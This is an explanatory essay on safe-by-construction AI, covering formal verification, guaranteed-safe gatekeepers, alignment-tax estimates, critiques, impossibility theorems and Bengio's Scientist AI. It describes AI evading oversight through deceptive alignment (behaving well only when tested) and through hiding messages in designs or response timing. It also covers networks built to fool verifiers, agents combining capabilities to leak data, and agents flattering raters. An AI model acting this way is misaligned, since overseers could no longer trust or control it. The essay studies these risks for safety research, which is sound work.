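# Safe-by-construction AI: formal verification, causal constraints and what they cost

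## What it means to build safety into an AI system

Safe-by-construction AI is an approach in which engineers state a safety property in advance, then design or train a system so that it has that property. The more common practice is to train a system first, look for bad behaviour, and patch or block whatever turns up. Safe-by-construction AI draws on formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically, and on the theory of causation, which describes how changing one thing alters another. Formal verification is about as old as neural networks, to which it is now applied. Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct in 1949, a year after he described a simple kind of learning network (Albarghouthi, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

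### Testing, filtering and constraining

A delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements must never enter the road. Its maker could test it by running thousands of trips and counting how often it enters the road. The maker could instead filter its outputs with a second program, usually another learned model, that scores each command for danger and blocks the dangerous ones. A third option is to constrain the design so that the robot cannot carry out a command that would take it into the road.

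Testing finds failures, and everybody in this field wants more of it, but a clean result doesn't rule out failures in untested conditions. A thousand trips in dry weather give no information about how a vehicle will handle a kerb under snow. A learned filter has the same weakness, since its maker can only test it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a study that collected over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use, but adds that developers have made such attacks much more laborious.

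The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, defines safe-by-design as specifying safety properties in advance and achieving them with mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. RESI takes cryptography as its model. Early ciphers were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined security precisely and built schemes that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions. The analogy is encouraging but incomplete, because a cryptographer can define most of the relevant world on paper, while a robot's maker has to describe something as complicated as a street.

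### Networks and how people train them

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, built from layers of simple operations. Albarghouthi's smallest example takes a number x, computes 2x + 1, and replaces a negative result with zero, so f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). The 2 and the 1 are its *weights*. A network that turns camera pixels into steering commands may have millions of them, and nobody chooses them by hand.

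Engineers find the weights by *gradient descent*. They start from random values, measure the network's error on examples with a formula called the loss, calculate how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, and shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this, often millions of times. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot has no correct answers to copy, so it tries actions and receives a numerical reward, perhaps +1 for a delivered parcel and −100 for entering the road. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Both methods improve an average over the situations that came up in training, and that average can be very good even if the system causes a disaster in rare cases.

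Proving a network fully correct is usually impossible because tasks such as recognising a cat have no mathematical definition, which is why people use learning for them. Albarghouthi points out that one can still specify things a system must not do, such as exceed a speed limit or enter a dangerous part of a plant. Staying off the road is another example of such a requirement.

### The form of a guarantee

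Nearly every guarantee in this field has the same shape:

> Under assumptions M, property S holds for every situation in a set X. The weaker version is that the probability of harm is at most e.

For the robot, let S be "the wheels never cross the kerb line". Let X contain every trip that starts more than half a metre from the kerb, by the robot's own measurement, at no more than 1 metre per second. M has three parts: the distance measurement is never off by more than 10 cm, the brakes respond within 0.1 seconds, and they then slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second. The maker adds a rule that the robot must brake to a halt and wait for help as soon as the measured distance falls to half a metre. At that moment the true distance is at least 40 cm. The robot rolls up to 10 cm before the brakes respond and up to v²/2a = 1/4 metre while they work, a total of at most 35 cm.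 It therefore stops at least 5 cm from the kerb, whatever its neural network outputs.

A robot can have an accident even when the proof of its safety is correct. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish an *abstract* guarantee, which concerns a model, from an *operational* one, which concerns the machine in its surroundings. If the model has a property, and the assumptions linking that model to the real system and its surroundings hold, then the real system has the property too. If an assumption fails, the proof is still valid for the model but no longer applies to the machine.

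Each of the three letters can go wrong separately. S can leave out something that matters. A robot that parks across the pavement and forces a wheelchair user into the traffic still satisfies "the wheels never cross the kerb line". *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a real case from a project in which AI agents wrote security software and a proof tool checked it. While writing code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. Every proof went through and the opening handshake worked, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. No proof covered the order of the fields because nobody had specified it.

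M fails when wet leaves reduce braking, but it can also fail inside the computer. Verifiers for neural networks usually reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded ones, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, in a standard 64-bit format with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that are harmless in exact arithmetic but change their behaviour when they detect the numerical quirks of a particular deployment. These networks misled every verifier they tested. The attack requires a malicious builder, so it is weak evidence about accidents, but it shows that there is no natural limit to how far a network's deployed behaviour can differ from its behaviour in exact arithmetic.

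X fails when a helper sets the robot down 20 cm from the kerb. Proofs about software can have a similar limit. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a method for proving properties of a software library as used by one test program, so the proof covers only the calls that program makes.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled machines. About 54% of the assumption labels concerned modelling, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. The assumption about the robot's 10 cm measurement error falls in the sensing and perception group, and it is probably the one most likely to fail on a real street.

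### Soundness, completeness and weaker kinds of evidence

A verifier takes a system and a property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if it settles every question given enough time, though definitions vary slightly. Szász and colleagues require only that it return "true" for every true property, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete by Szász and colleagues' definition.

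A designer who can't have both soundness and completeness should normally give up completeness, because an incomplete verifier only keeps some safe robots in the depot, while an unsound one lets dangerous robots out. Soundness is still relative to M, as the rounding example shows.

A proof covers every member of X, including situations nobody has met, while a test result covers only the trips that took place. A *statistical bound* falls between the two, using a sample of trips to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the robot enters the road with probability p on each trip, independently of other trips, the chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, 3,000 clean trips in a row would occur only about 5% of the time, so a maker who observes them can say with 95% confidence that p is below one in a thousand. In general, bounding the rate at p with this confidence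 takes about 3/p clean trips. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million, and any change to the network restarts the count.

The bound also assumes that future trips come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Driving in a new city breaks that assumption, and so does a road sign that someone has painted over. So when a guarantee has the form "probability at most e", it matters a good deal whether e is derived from a model of the world or estimated from trials.

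The most capable general-purpose systems have no strong guarantee of either kind. Casper and Mindermann hope for numerical safety bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but state that current methods cannot provide them for the behaviour of frontier models.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Some proposals restrict causes and effects, which can be drawn in a *causal graph*. Each node in the graph is a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. Suppose the robot has a lamp that usually comes on after dark, and the robot strays into the road more often in the dark because its camera works less well. The graph has one arrow from darkness to the lamp and another from darkness to road entry, but none from the lamp to road entry.

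Suppose half of all trips happen in the dark, and the lamp is on for 90% of dark trips and 10% of daylight trips. The robot enters the road on 4% of dark trips and 1% of daylight trips, whether or not the lamp is on. Of the trips with the lamp on, 90% are dark, so the robot enters the road on 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 1% = 3.7% of them. With the lamp off, the rate is 1.3%. A manager who compares these rates in the logs might well blame the lamps and order them removed.

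That would achieve nothing. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, which deletes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. If the manager forces every lamp on, half the trips are still dark and the rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5%. The rate is also 2.5% if the manager forces every lamp off. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(road | lamp on) is 3.7% and P(road | do(lamp on)) is 2.5%. The calculation needs the right graph, and we often can't identify it from the logs alone, so the graph belongs among the assumptions in M.

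A *causal constraint* limits which paths in such a graph may shape a system's training or carry its influence. If customers' ratings serve as the reward, the robot's behaviour affects customers' moods, which affect the ratings and, through training, the robot's weights. Training could then favour whatever pleases customers, whether or not it is good. The maker can cut this path by never training the robot on ratings that result from its own deliveries.

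### Where a constraint can sit

A constraint can be built into a network's weights. The maker trains the network so that a verifier can prove that, for every camera image in a given set, the network never steers towards the road. The property still holds when the network is moved to another system, as long as that system's arithmetic matches the arithmetic assumed in the proof.

Safety can be built into the training objective, as a penalty for entering the road or as a cut causal path like the one above. This is often the easiest place to put it, but it also makes the guarantee depend most heavily on assumptions about training, because a network trained towards a goal may not have reached it.

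The constraint can also sit in the program around the model, like the half-metre braking rule, which works for any network. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that spend money and send documents. In its example, a travel agency's agent books a family's trip under a formal contract that limits spending to 2,000 euros and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent must attach a proof to each action showing that it keeps the contract, and a checking program runs the action only if the proof is correct, so a hijacked agent is held to the same limits as any other. The family still has to trust the checker, the software around it, and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world.

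This last arrangement is a lot like filtering, since both block actions, and the two are less distinct than their names suggest. But the braking rule comes from a specification, with an argument made beforehand that covers every command the network could issue, while the only support for a learned filter is its record on past commands.

### What it costs

Four costs recur in the evidence.

- *Training compute* is the computing work needed to produce the system.
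- *Checking compute* is the work of proving the property, once before release or again at every action.
- *Capability cost* is the performance lost when the safer method replaces the ordinary one. A robot that halts half a metre from every kerb will fail to deliver on narrow pavements.
- *Human labour* covers writing specifications, building models of the surroundings, and reviewing both.

For either kind of compute, the *compute overhead* is the safer method's use divided by the ordinary method's use on the same task.

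An older name for the total burden of building in safety is the "alignment tax", a term from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines it as the extra developer time or compute an aligned system needs, or the performance it loses, relative to an unaligned one. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and if it is at its maximum, the aligned system is useless. The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses: finding actors willing to accept the tax and doing research to lower it.

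*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines lost performance as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Jan Leike, in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, prefers to convert lost performance into compute. If the safer model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match the ordinary model, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

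Researchers disagree about whether there must be a tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition, which looks too strong. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports safety training with no loss of accuracy on general tasks. Leike describes a negative tax, in which people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained to follow instructions over a 175-billion-parameter one without that training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. But all these results concern training that makes good behaviour more likely without proving that it will occur, so they give little idea of how large the tax would be if a proof were required.

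The size of the tax matters because developers can choose not to take it on. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to a rival's less aligned model. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways. Delay adds to the tax as well. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, during which a company could have been selling the unaligned version. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that complexity matters too, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing training process.

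The tolerable alignment tax can be far higher for AI systems that don't have to compete in a market. Leike considers systems that do alignment research for their own developer. If that research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11% of the budget.

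## The argument for guarantees based on a world model, a specification and a verifier

The half-metre braking rule works for any neural network because it sits outside the network and relies on a simple description of the street. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a similar approach for AI systems that run power grids, screen DNA orders or rewrite old software. Their seventeen-author position paper brought together several research agendas that were already converging. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show quantitatively that a system is safe enough, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do.

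### Why they think tests fall short

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a million safe miles are evidence about the next million, but they worry that conditions can change between testing and use. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and the test miles would then no longer reflect current traffic. Powerful AI will itself create situations nobody has seen before, so Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that such shifts will happen. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then, a possibility known as *deceptive alignment*, which more tests of the same kind would not expose. Some people will also attack the system on purpose. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

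Proponents' favourite precedent is the bridge. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory. A theory of how a structure works lets engineers draw conclusions about loads that nobody has tried. This is a good argument for having a theory, but it doesn't show that one is available for the places where AI will operate. Most of the dispute below is about whether one is.

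### The three components

A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct. The world model is needed because most harms depend on what an output causes in a particular situation. For example, whether the command "turn left ten degrees" is safe depends on what is to the left.

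The system's policy π is the rule that picks its next action from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the robot's wheels cross the kerb. The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), often as a range. A guaranteed safe AI system combines all four, with V's result inside a permitted range, ideally set with public input.

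The world model returns a *set* of distributions because some things have no known probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian might stop, walk on or turn back, with unknown probabilities, and the robot's risk of hitting the pedestrian is 0, 0.00002 or 0.00008 respectively. The verifier then has to use the worst figure, 0.00008. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*. It can be vague as long as it is never wrong, like a forecast that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. But a vague model makes the gatekeeper reject plans that would have been safe.

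Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table condenses their levels.

| | World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0: none, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Low | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 1: human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 1–5: tests, from improvised ones to automated attacks that exploit the system's internals |
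| Middle | 2: a learned generator of causal models; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties; 4: logic whose terms neural networks interpret; 5: AI-written parts that people audit | 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever |
| High | 4: models with a proof that they simplify physics soundly | 6: hand-written formal rules for broad safety properties | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |
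| Top | 5: none, because the property holds in every possible world | 7: everything people want, in all contexts | 10: as 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. They put hand-built world models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous, since an engineer building one can get the braking figure wrong. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it. The kerb robot has a level 3 specification and a level 10 proof.

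The AI that proposes the actions can be arbitrarily large and opaque. Ammann agrees with critics that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a big model, but says the guarantees were never meant to be about the weights. The framework's defenders prefer to model the world rather than the network because the world may be simpler. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays it well. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that whether this holds in other domains is an empirical question.

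### How a gatekeeper decides

A *gatekeeper* is a program that stands between an AI and the world and lets through only what it can approve. A typical design works like this:

1. The AI proposes an action, or a policy for a limited period, and may attach a proof that it meets the specification.
2. The verifier checks the proof or computes an upper bound on the probability of harm under the world model.
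3. If the bound is within the limit, the gatekeeper releases the action. If not, a simple and trusted backup controller takes over.
4. A monitor compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions, and switches to the backup if they disagree.
5. At the end of the period the AI needs a fresh approval, or the system moves to a safe state.

The limited period matters because errors in the world model accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model remains safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

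Short approvals can still protect a system for a long time. In what Ammann describes as the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still keep the system safe a couple of steps from now, not that the AI's whole plan is safe. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds, the delivery robot covers 20 cm in two steps. It then needs 35 cm to stop, and its distance measurement may be off by 10 cm. So while the measured distance to the kerb is above 65 cm, the network can safely do anything for two steps, even drive straight at the road.

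This relies on having a safe state to fall back to. A delivery robot can stand still, but a car on a motorway can't just switch off its controller. Dalrymple and colleagues say that such systems need their own backup that can bring them to safety. It is harder to say what the backup would be for an AI that manages a hospital's drug supply, where doing nothing also hurts people.

Often nobody knows which world model is right. Suppose an AI proposes a plan for switching loads on a power grid, and the operator accepts at most a 0.0001 probability of a blackout. Engineers have three models of the grid and weight each by its probability given the data.

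| World model | Weight | Bound on probability of harm | Weight × bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.000518 |

The plan has a tenth of the permitted risk under model A and just meets the limit under B, but the weighted bound is about 0.00052, roughly five times the limit, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. Almost all of that total comes from C, which the engineers think is 99% likely to be wrong. They could meet the limit either by collecting data until C's weight falls below about 0.0016 or by asking the AI for a plan that reduces the risk of harm under C to below about 0.008.

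One weakness of the calculation is that it assumes one of the three models is right. If the engineers assign a weight of 0.001 to "none of these" and assume that harm is certain in that case, this adds 0.001 to the bound, which is ten times the limit, so no plan could pass. A guarantee this tight therefore requires either great confidence that the list includes the right model or some limit on harm that holds even if all the models are wrong.

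The other weak point is that the system may fail to find the relevant models. Computing exact weights over all possible theories is normally intractable, so a real system would sample theories or train a network to estimate their weights, as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal would. Such estimates improve with more computing, but Ammann concedes that they may be missing something at any moment. If a program drew 100 theories independently in proportion to their weights, it would miss model C 37% of the time. In those cases, it would report a bound of about 0.00002 and release the plan.

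Dalrymple and colleagues argue that much of the work of checking can be shared across AIs. A developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI, whereas a world model and a specification can be reused. This seems right for the human labour of writing them, but the verifier still has to run on each new proposal.

### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already made a more sweeping proposal. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task, will be as good at breaking into computers as the best human hackers, and that some of it will be hostile or controlled by hostile people. Training one AI to behave well doesn't protect against somebody else's AI, so they want machines that physically can't carry out a dangerous command without a proof of safety.

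"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" builds on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The paper adds *provably compliant hardware*, such as a graphics chip that runs only programs with a valid proof, and *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks a formal rule before a device acts. A *meta-contract* sets the rules for how people may change the other contracts, for instance by a vote.

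They consider a terrorist group that wants to design a virus with AI, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. In their scheme, the group has to get past four safeguards. The design program won't produce a sequence without a proof that it is safe for humans, the data centre won't run an uncertified design program, the synthesis machine won't make the DNA, and the drones won't take off.

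The scheme is conceivable because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for the proof language MetaMath takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let an untrusted AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping them find gaps in it. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, as they expected in 2023.

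Their proposal mostly does away with neural networks in the finished product, unlike the later framework. A network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would then extract the method and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They expect no loss of performance because they think networks are special only in how they learn, not in how they run. They point out that older methods beat networks on basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation, but this is weak evidence about translation or driving, so they were guessing how much capability the rewrite would lose.

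The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI. Tegmark and Omohundro base the "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable enemy may find it.

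The reasoning is sound for a fully described finite machine, since one could in principle prove its safety by checking every state. But a machine with just 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ states, and the shortest proof might be far too long for anyone to find or store. If no proof exists, the machine has a flaw. In practice, though, it will only be known that nobody has a proof, which doesn't imply a flaw. They have a better argument that doesn't need Gödel. If people can't tell which systems have flaws, and enemies are good at finding them, it's prudent to rely only on systems with proofs. This argument shows that proofs are valuable, but not whether they are worth the resources they require.

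### The objections

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the most detailed critique. According to Dickson, advocates promise failure rates of 0% for complex software in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 framework allows for probabilities of harm in the specification and doesn't depend on a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe is right about that paper, but Dickson's criticism applies more to Tegmark and Omohundro, who repeatedly write about what an AI "provably cannot do".

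Dickson's main objection is that any proof will be about a world model, which simplifies the world, and that even a good model needs detailed data on how things stand at the start. He gives the example of the Mars lander Perseverance, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but none that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

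Ammann answers that a model can leave a great deal out and still be sound. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a human body. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says it is beyond current capabilities.

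In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro proposes a different approach that illustrates what he means by designing systems so that people can verify them. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and synthesis machines would make nothing else. A proof would then only have to show that the machine keeps to the list and that nobody can tamper with it. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would not cover that judgement. Omohundro points out that engineers often restrict designs in this way. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable, instead of analysing every arrangement of transistors that physics allows.

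This is a good reply, and it works best where society can forbid whatever it doesn't understand without losing much. A biologist with a new sequence would have to wait for the board's decision. The restriction reduces what people can do, and it would reduce what an AI can do much more if the AI's whole purpose is to do new things.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof could become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay inside them. Ammann limits the aim further, to AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Goertzel also suspects that any AGI with such a proof would need an infeasible amount of computing, and this objection is harder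 to answer.

The next objection is that nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers ordinary life, and an AI that optimises hard against an imperfect definition will tend to find the gaps. For example, a program that must not damage anything on the internet might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every server the program could reach, including its bugs, which is impossible. Omohundro would instead replace the server's software with a formally verified version. This approach would require a very large number of specifications, but each would be possible to write.

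Ammann doesn't think the approach is suited to chatbots, because language is too open-ended, or to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She sees it as a way to contain a dangerous AI while still using it for useful work on electrical grids, supply chains or research and development, where the specification can list the states the system must avoid.

A hostile AI could also hide a message in the details of a design that meets the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the design is the only one that solves the problem. The AI can then only hand it over or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If ten designs solve the problem, the AI has eleven options, counting refusal, and can convey up to about 3.5 bits (log₂ 11). Few engineering problems have a single solution. A commenter also noted that an AI could signal through how long it takes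 to answer, which a proof about the design wouldn't cover.

Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing fault. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular piece of software, as Ammann says, but they can't reveal flaws in a circuit. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their memory chips. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase a device's secret keys, but they list proving that such sensors would catch every physically possible attack as an unsolved problem, so Dickson's objection still stands.

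Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down co-authorship of the 2024 paper, raised a more general complaint in reply to Ammann. He said that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the agenda is feasible, but the dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. He called the agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration, which others thought unfair to a programme less than a year old. He also argued that runtime monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring is meant to detect when that model fails. But his complaint about the shifting scope is serious, because an AI that runs a power grid safely does nothing to restrain another AI that has no gatekeeper.

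### What mathematics rules out

Some limits would remain even with a perfect model of the world, and RESI considers finding them part of its work. Its planned output includes new mechanisms, working demonstrations and maps of what is achievable under stated assumptions. It also expects some impossibility results to show that a problem was badly posed. RESI has not yet settled the topics of its working groups, so it has no results to assess, but three existing theorems illustrate the kind of limit it wants to find.

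**Rice's theorem** (1953) states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose a verifier could always decide correctly whether a robot controller will ever drive into the road. For any program P, we could write a controller that stands still while it runs P and drives into the road if P finishes. This controller is safe exactly when P runs for ever, so the verifier could decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

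The same example shows that some safe controllers have no proof of safety in a given sound formal system. If they all had one, we could run a controller while searching for its proof. Eventually either the robot would enter the road or we would find the proof, so we would have the verifier already shown to be impossible. When memory is unlimited, then, the lack of a proof doesn't imply a flaw, and Tegmark and Omohundro need their assumption that computers are finite.

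Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is sound and complete for all programs. Sound verifiers that sometimes return "unknown" are still possible, and so are complete ones for restricted classes, such as neural networks of fixed size with simple operations, for which verification is decidable though NP-complete. Omohundro's reply applies here because nobody has to verify arbitrary programs. A gatekeeper can reject any program that lacks a proof, and designers can write programs so that they are easier to prove safe.

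**Incompleteness from Kolmogorov complexity** is a newer claim. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a million random digits have high complexity and a million zeros have low. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it must obey as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output obeys the policy". The theorem is that a sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough.

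Suppose such proofs existed for n = 1,000,000. A program could go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one of this form, and print its x. That program might take 10,000 bits, plus a few more to write down n, yet it would describe a string that, according to the proof, has no description under a million bits.

Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity does not establish a fundamental limit on AI safety, although Hasan presents it as one. The theorem rules out proofs that a string is both compliant and complex, and the obstacle is proving complexity, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be impossible for any string beyond a certain complexity. Proving compliance alone can be easy. Suppose a string contains a million random sensor readings and a list of speeds, and the policy requires every speed to be below 1 metre per second.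 A computer can check the list, and the record of the check is a proof of compliance, however random the readings are. Incompleteness does arise for policies that no program can decide, such as "never enters the road at any future time", but Rice's theorem already shows that such policies are undecidable.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, much as Tegmark and Omohundro do. This is sensible for other reasons, but it wouldn't get around the limit if the limit were real, because there is nothing to attach when a case has no proof in the verifier's formal system.

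**Combining safe agents can produce an unsafe system.** Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this by modelling an AI system as a set of capabilities, with rules for which combinations produce new ones. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can never reach f, but the two agents together can. For instance, one agent can read customers' medical records but can't send anything out, and another can send email but can't see the records. Each passes its own safety check, but together they can leak the records.

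This means we can't infer that a system is safe just because each part is safe alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this phenomenon for decades as privilege escalation. It matters more now because developers assemble AI agents from many tools. Spera examined 900 recorded tool-using runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained steps that needed several capabilities at once. That figure doesn't measure how often these joint requirements lead to harm.

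The theorem still allows one to check the combined system directly, by starting with all its capabilities and applying rules until nothing new appears. This takes time proportional to the size of the rule set. Removing a capability from a safe system never makes it unsafe. Under the paper's definition, it is therefore easy to decide whether a given set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe one: check that the set is unsafe and that removing any single member makes it safe. Spera nonetheless claims that this problem is coNP-complete, and so probably intractable. Listing *all* the minimal unsafe sets can take exponentially long, because there may be exponentially many.

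Component proofs also remain useful if they cover the connections between components. In *assume-guarantee* reasoning, each part comes with a proof that it behaves well provided the parts connected to it meet certain conditions, and a further proof shows that they do. The email agent's contract might state that it receives no medical data, and the pair would then fail the check before anyone switched it on. This is closer to Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to build large proofs out of small ones. With both methods, however, the combined system will pass the check if nobody has written into the model that connecting medical records to email creates a leak.

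## The safety theorem for a predictor trained without regard to consequences

A gatekeeper needs a world model, and nobody can write one by hand for open-ended tasks. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train one from data. But a trained model might mislead the people who rely on it, and then the gatekeeper would be of little use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right kind of training makes this very unlikely, and proves a theorem that bounds the probability. The proof is correct and takes a few lines. But the bound depends on two numbers that nobody knows how to calculate, so the theorem is useful only if the arguments that they are small hold up.

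### A predictor without goals

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio blames AI agents' recent misbehaviour on the way developers train them. Models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the models for getting results, including the approval of human raters, and flattery often earns more approval than the truth.

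LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, is built around the *Predictor*, a network that takes a statement such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the design, divides agency into a system's range of possible actions, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. The paper claims that a system needs all three to escape human control, so the design restricts the first two and leaves intelligence alone. The Predictor can still forecast what a fraudster would do. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

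The Predictor's training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, which weights every theory by its prior probability times the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior halves with each extra bit in the theory's description, so a theory ten bits longer than another must make the data 1,024 times as probable to get the same weight. The answer to a question is the weighted average of all the theories' answers. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, an ordinary network may learn either one, but the average still gives harm some probability.

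### Earlier bounds on harm

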